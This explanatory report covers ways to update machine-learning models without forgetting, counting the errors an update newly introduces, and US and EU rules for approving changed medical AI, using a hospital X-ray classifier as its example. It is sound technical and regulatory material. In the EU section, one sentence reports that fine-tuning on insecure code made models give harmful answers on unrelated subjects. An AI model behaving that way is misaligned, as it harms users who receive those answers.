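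In Li and colleagues' long sequence of updates, EWC removed only about a third of the gap on older snapshots, whereas replaying half removed more than 90%. EWC also did slightly worse than that replay on the current snapshot. Another penalty, Learning without Forgetting, discourages changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights. It made no difference to either gap.

EWC struggles with many updates, likely for several reasons. The original paper derived the penalty for only two tasks, and *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that others have questioned its use for more. With each update, developers must either store another set of weights and F values or merge the penalties into one, as *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) describes. If the penalties add up, more weights become hard to change,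 which limits new learning. The F values also describe the model near its old weights, so they become less accurate as the weights change.

### Small added modules

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the old weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer's weights form a table of numbers, W, with perhaps 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + c · BA

where c is a fixed scale, B has 2,048 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 2,048 columns. The number r, called the *rank*, is small. With r = 32, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million, or 3%. B usually starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. Training needs much less memory, but each example still has to pass through the whole model, so the saving in computing time is smaller.

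Freezing W does not stop the model from forgetting, because every input passes through W′. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025), a language model with 1.3 billion parameters learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA.

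Lin and colleagues cite Biderman and colleagues (2024), who found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less. Their results with a simpler training algorithm show a similar pattern. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much the words of an answer overlap with the correct one. The gentlest settings scored 0.36 on the new facts and 0.14 on NaturalQuestions. LoRA's best score on the new facts was 0.58, with 0.09 on NaturalQuestions. Full fine-tuning reached 0.65 on the new facts but only 0.01 on NaturalQuestions. At a lower learning rate, full fine-tuning scored 0.56 and 0.05, so it forgot more than LoRA while learning about the same amount. However, LoRA did slightly more damage on mathematics in this comparison.

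A hospital can prevent any forgetting on originals by switching the module on only for photographs. Originals then pass through the old weights and get the same answers as before. The software must be able to tell the two formats apart, which is easy if photographs arrive through a separate app but harder if staff upload everything to one folder. The hospital also has to maintain a separate module for each new format.

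### Updating selected memory slots

Lin and colleagues' own method, *sparse memory fine-tuning*, changes only the parts of a model that it uses more for a new fact than for ordinary text. The model must have a memory layer, which in their experiments had a million slots and replaced one of the usual layers. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of numbers. For each token, the layer finds the slots whose keys best match the current signal and outputs a weighted average of their values. It does this four times with different queries and reads 32 slots each time.

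The method first counts how often each slot is read in a batch of new text. It then gives slot i the score

(share of the batch's reads that go to slot i) × ln( (N + 1) / (n_i + 1) )

where N is the number of batches in a background sample of general text, here 1,000, and n_i is the number of those in which the model reads slot i. A slot that every background batch uses scores zero, because ln(1,001/1,001) = 0. It may help with grammar, say, so changing it could damage unrelated answers. If a slot receives 1% of the reads but appears in only 9 background batches, its score is 0.01 × ln(1,001/10), or about 0.046. Training then updates the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

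With this method, the score on NaturalQuestions fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods. Choosing the slots by raw counts, without comparing them with background counts from general text, caused more forgetting. Developers can store the background counts with the model, so later updates don't need the old text.

The result has some limits. Lin and colleagues chose the best training algorithm for each method, so theirs used a different one from full fine-tuning and LoRA. When all three used the same algorithm, theirs still forgot less, but by a smaller margin. The model with memory layers also started with better scores. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) removes one practical obstacle by adding memory layers to already trained models, and again reports minimal forgetting. Both papers tested models on factual questions in ordinary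 text, so neither shows that new memory values can help a model read an unfamiliar kind of image.

### Leaving the weights alone

A system built on a language model can receive new information in its prompt. This causes no lasting forgetting, because the model is unchanged once the information is removed. But the model has to process the extra material with every request. The hospital's X-ray classifier accepts only an image, so using this method would require replacing it with a model that accepts prompts.

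The simplest version puts labelled examples in the prompt. As described earlier, this greatly improved GPT-4's results on one set of chest X-rays. Zhang and colleagues found that the examples helped almost as much when they came from a different source than the new cases, within the same dataset. This gives some reason to hope that labelled originals could help such a model with photographs, though Zhang and colleagues did not test that change.

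Badly chosen examples can lower accuracy, much as badly mixed training data can. GPT-4 scored 75.7% on NIH chest X-rays when given eight examples split equally between two classes, but 66.3% when seven of the eight came from one class. On a different X-ray set, however, it did slightly better with an uneven split. The researchers also chose examples in which the image's style predicted the answer, then tested GPT-4 on images where that link was reversed. On coloured digits, its accuracy fell from 89.6% with no examples to 49.0% with two, then rose to 80.3% with eight.

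*Retrieval* suits new facts better than new skills. Developers divide documents into passages and store them in a searchable index. When a user asks a question, the software finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. To cover a newly approved drug, the hospital only has to add a document. Lin and colleagues accept that retrieval is the natural choice today for the factual tasks they tested, but doubt that it would work as well for reasoning or coding, where it is harder to know what to retrieve.

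A *tool* is a separate program that the model can call, such as a calculator. Wang and colleagues argue that some inputs need retrieval or tools because no practical change to a model's weights can handle them. Their examples include events after training and exact arithmetic with long numbers. The argument is convincing for private documents that developers never see, but weaker for recent facts in general, because developers can collect and train on documents about them, as Lin and colleagues did with trivia.

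All these methods depend on the model being able to read the input. Wang and colleagues distinguish an unfamiliar medical image, which requires adapting the model to that kind of image, from a question about yesterday's news, which requires retrieval. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 and Gemini sorted tissue slides into two classes with close to 50% accuracy, which is chance level, even with eight examples in the prompt. If a model's layers discard the detail that separates the classes, they also discard it from the labelled examples.

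Retrieval has a similar weakness. If the system searches for past X-rays that resemble a new photograph, and glare dominates the photograph's features, it may return other images with glare instead of X-rays of patients with the same disease. A tool that converts the photograph into a familiar format can help, but only if the conversion preserves the necessary information.

Changing the weights may not be enough if the input stage stays the same. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the tokenizer may limit performance as new text becomes less like the text used to build its vocabulary.

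### The methods compared

The last column assumes that the input stage preserves the information needed for the answer.

| Method | Access to old data | Compute | Forgetting | Ability to handle a truly new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All of it | Highest, and grows with the archive | None from the order of training, though pooling can lower accuracy | Good, with enough labelled examples |
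| Replay | A sample at every update | Cost of the update, plus about a third if 25% replay is added on top | Low in large language-model tests | Good, with enough labelled examples |
| Elastic weight consolidation | A sample once, to estimate F | Slightly more than fine-tuning, with extra memory | Moderate to high over many updates | Limited if the format requires changes to important weights |
| LoRA | None | Less memory than full fine-tuning | Often high while the module is on, none while it is off | Possible, but a small module may learn less |
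| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Background counts of slot use | Few weights to update, but needs memory layers | Low in tests on facts | Untested |
| Examples in the prompt | None | No training, but a longer prompt every time | None once the examples are removed | Only if the model already extracts the right features |
| Retrieval and tools | None for training | No training, but a search or program to run | None in the weights | Poor, unless a tool can convert the format |

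## Re-testing and approving a changed model

Suppose the hospital retrains its X-ray classifier with phone photographs included, then tests both versions on the same 1,000 X-rays. The old version gets 900 right and the new one gets 920, so accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. The new version fixes 50 of the old errors, but it also gets 30 X-rays (3%) wrong that the old one got right.

With three newly broken cases for every five fixed, the update still does more harm than good if each broken case does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as each fixed case prevents. This could easily happen if the fixed cases are slightly enlarged hearts and the broken ones include collapsed lungs. Doctors may also be less likely to catch the new errors. After a year with the old version, they know which of its results to double-check, and they have little reason to check the kind it always got right.

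### Counting what an update breaks

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. A *positive flip* is the reverse. The change in accuracy is the share of all cases that are positive flips minus the share that are negative flips.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured negative flips in image classifiers, which are images that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. They compared two copies of ResNet-152, a standard network, that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would introduce new errors on about 5% of the test images and leave accuracy unchanged.

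A more accurate model can still introduce new errors. When the researchers replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, the error rate fell from 30.24% to 25.85%, but 4.89% of the images were negative flips, which ResNet-18 had classified correctly and ResNet-50 got wrong. ResNet-50 must have corrected about 9.3% of the images, so it introduced roughly one new error for every two it corrected.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found the same problem in released language models. One update they studied was from Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) to Qwen3-8B (April 2025). On 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points. But the new model gave wrong answers to 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly. That is 29.3% of the old correct answers, or about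 12% of all questions, which is the figure to compare with the 4.89% for images. On school mathematics, the same update lost only 31 of 1,196 correct answers.

The MMLU-Pro figure probably overstates how much knowledge the update removed. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the old one was right only about 42% of the time, so some of its correct answers were presumably lucky guesses. On these questions, the old model's confidence partly predicted which answers would flip, with an AUC of 0.81. On one small set of programming problems, the AUC was 0.45, which is no better than guessing.

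### What it costs to reduce flips

*Distillation* trains a new model to imitate an old model's outputs as well as to give the correct labels. On its own, this also encourages the new model to copy the old one's errors. Yan and colleagues therefore developed *focal distillation*, which adds this term to the ordinary training loss:

Σ [α + β · 1(old model right on x_i)] · D(new(x_i), old(x_i))

D measures the difference between the two models' outputs, and 1(…) equals 1 if the old model classified the training image correctly and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, an image the old model got right counts six times as much as one it got wrong.

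They also tried *ensembles*, which average the outputs of several networks and so remove much of the chance variation between training runs. The table compares both methods with ordinary training. The share of fixed cases can be calculated from the other three columns.

| Update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | Old error rate | New error rate | Newly broken | Newly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
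| Focal distillation | 30.24% | 26.32% | 2.90% | 6.82% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 26.07% | 22.20% | 1.64% | 5.51% |

Focal distillation prevented about 2 points of negative flips but also about 2.5 points of positive ones, because a network that stays close to the old one keeps some of its errors. The ensembles lost no accuracy, but they needed 16 times as many parameters, and the old version had to be an ensemble too.

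Changing the training data can make the trade-off worse. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training images per class, focal distillation cut negative flips from 3.98% to 2.89% but raised the error rate from 23.65% to 25.20%. When they instead doubled the number of classes and tested on the original classes, it cut negative flips only from 8.05% to 7.07%. A hospital that adds a new diagnosis to its classifier can therefore expect less help from this method than one that adds more examples of existing diagnoses.

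Another approach is to keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers case by case, which *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions in a short survey. Sheng and Lu tried this on three updates by sending the 10% of questions that looked riskiest back to the old model. Accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points. The gains were small because the old model also gets questions wrong that the new one gets right. The 1.8-point gain amounts to about three problems in a set of only 164 programming problems.

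### Which tests to repeat

Test results apply only to the version tested. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment on retinal photographs, changing only the random seed altered how classifiers handled photographs from an unfamiliar camera. After retraining, the hospital should therefore repeat every test it relies on, including those for separate formats, patient groups and outside institutions. It should also repeat tests with deliberately altered inputs, because *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports that an update can make a model less robust on individual cases.

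Counting flips takes fewer labels than measuring accuracy. If the classifier gives only yes-or-no answers, every disagreement between the two versions is a flip in one direction or the other. The hospital can run the new version silently alongside the old one and ask radiologists to label only the disagreements, which in the example are 80 of the 1,000 X-rays. Those labels are enough to calculate the change in accuracy across all 1,000, but they don't reveal errors that both versions make.

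Some updates leave some earlier test results valid. If the hospital uses a separate module only for photographs, the earlier results for originals still apply once it has confirmed that the outputs on originals are identical. Fine-tuning all the weights may change any answer, so the hospital has to test the model on originals again.

### What else must change

Decision thresholds also depend on the model version. If the new classifier gives lower probabilities overall, a threshold of 30% may miss patients whom the old version caught, even if the new one ranks patients better. The developers need to choose the threshold again and check the model's calibration, for example whether about 30% of patients given a probability of 30% have the disease. They also need to rebuild any detector of unfamiliar inputs that uses the old network's features.

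Other software may depend on the classifier's outputs. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes an imaginary hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses that estimate to set alarms after surgery, with tighter limits for high-risk patients. An update then makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients.

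Suppose the second program treats any risk above 20% as high. The old version gave one patient a risk of 25%, and the new one, more accurately, gives 15%, so the patient now gets looser alarm limits. Because the hospital chose the 20% cut-off using the old scores, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm program. Yan and colleagues say developers seldom update deployed networks because a new classifier can break the system around it.

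The hospital should also show doctors examples of the new version's errors, because the doctors learned when to trust the classifier from the old version.

### Change control plans in the United States

A device maker in the United States must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 offers an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

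FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes and the performance the maker expects from them.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

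The current version of the FDA's guidance, issued in August 2025, is not legally binding. It recommends that test data generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data, so it favours testing on shifted data over testing on data from the same sources.

Plans cover changes that would otherwise need a new application. According to StarFish Medical, a device-development company, suitable changes include better sensitivity and compatibility with additional imaging systems, but the FDA is unlikely to authorise vaguely described changes.

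A plan could therefore probably cover a new input format if the maker named it in advance and specified how to test it. Including another manufacturer's scanner is easier to justify than including phone photographs, which differ more from the original input. A plan for photographs might need to specify the app, the minimum resolution and how the software handles glare. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that changes outside a plan will usually need a new submission, and that departing from an authorised plan may put the device in breach of the law.

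The law also limits how far a series of small changes can lower the standard for later products. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the maker must compare the new device with the FDA-authorised version as it was before any changes under the plan.

According to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, the number of authorised plans rose markedly in 2024, mostly for heart and radiology devices. US regulations now include a class of radiology software whose name mentions such a plan, as the copy on CustomsMobile shows.

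### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements on *high-risk* systems, which include many medical devices. Their providers must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. As CERRE explains, a *substantial modification* is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

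The Act treats a substantially modified system as a new one, which needs a new assessment. Whoever makes the change becomes the system's provider, so a hospital that fine-tuned a purchased classifier on phone photographs could take on the manufacturer's duties. A system that keeps learning after release does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented in the original one, an arrangement much like a US change control plan.

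Under EU product guidance, a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. This would suit the separate module for photographs, but it is hard to apply to a fully fine-tuned network.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, July 2026). Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, must comply by 2 December 2027, and those covered by product-safety law, such as medical devices, by 2 August 2028 (Barnes & Thornburg, *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*).

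General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less. The computing used is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, since fine-tuning on insecure code was enough to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

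A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system without changing any weights. CERRE gives the example of a company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general-purpose chatbot.

### Too slow or too permissive?

Approval rules can delay useful corrections. If the hospital reads 10,000 X-rays a month, a six-month review of the new classifier allows 3,000 errors that the update would have prevented, but also avoids 1,800 that the update would have caused. A change control plan avoids that delay only for changes the maker foresaw. In an FDA webinar, Jessica Paulsen said that commenters on the draft guidance had asked the agency to allow more types of change in these plans.

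The opposite criticism is that plans allow changes that nobody has tested well enough. The regulator approves the testing method in advance, but the update can reach patients before the regulator has seen the results. In CERRE's surgical example, the update follows a plan the provider declared in advance, so it would probably not count as a substantial modification, even though it may disrupt the alarms. CERRE also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment, and so how many later changes need a new one.

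Under a plan that requires only that average accuracy not fall, the new classifier would pass, even though in 3% of cases it is wrong where the old one was right. A stricter plan might allow these negative flips in at most 1% of all cases and in none of 200 X-rays with collapsed lungs. Even if none of those 200 flipped, the true flip rate for such X-rays could be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three. The new classifier would fail the stricter plan, but patients would then wait for its 50 corrections until the developers had fixed enough of the 30 new errors.
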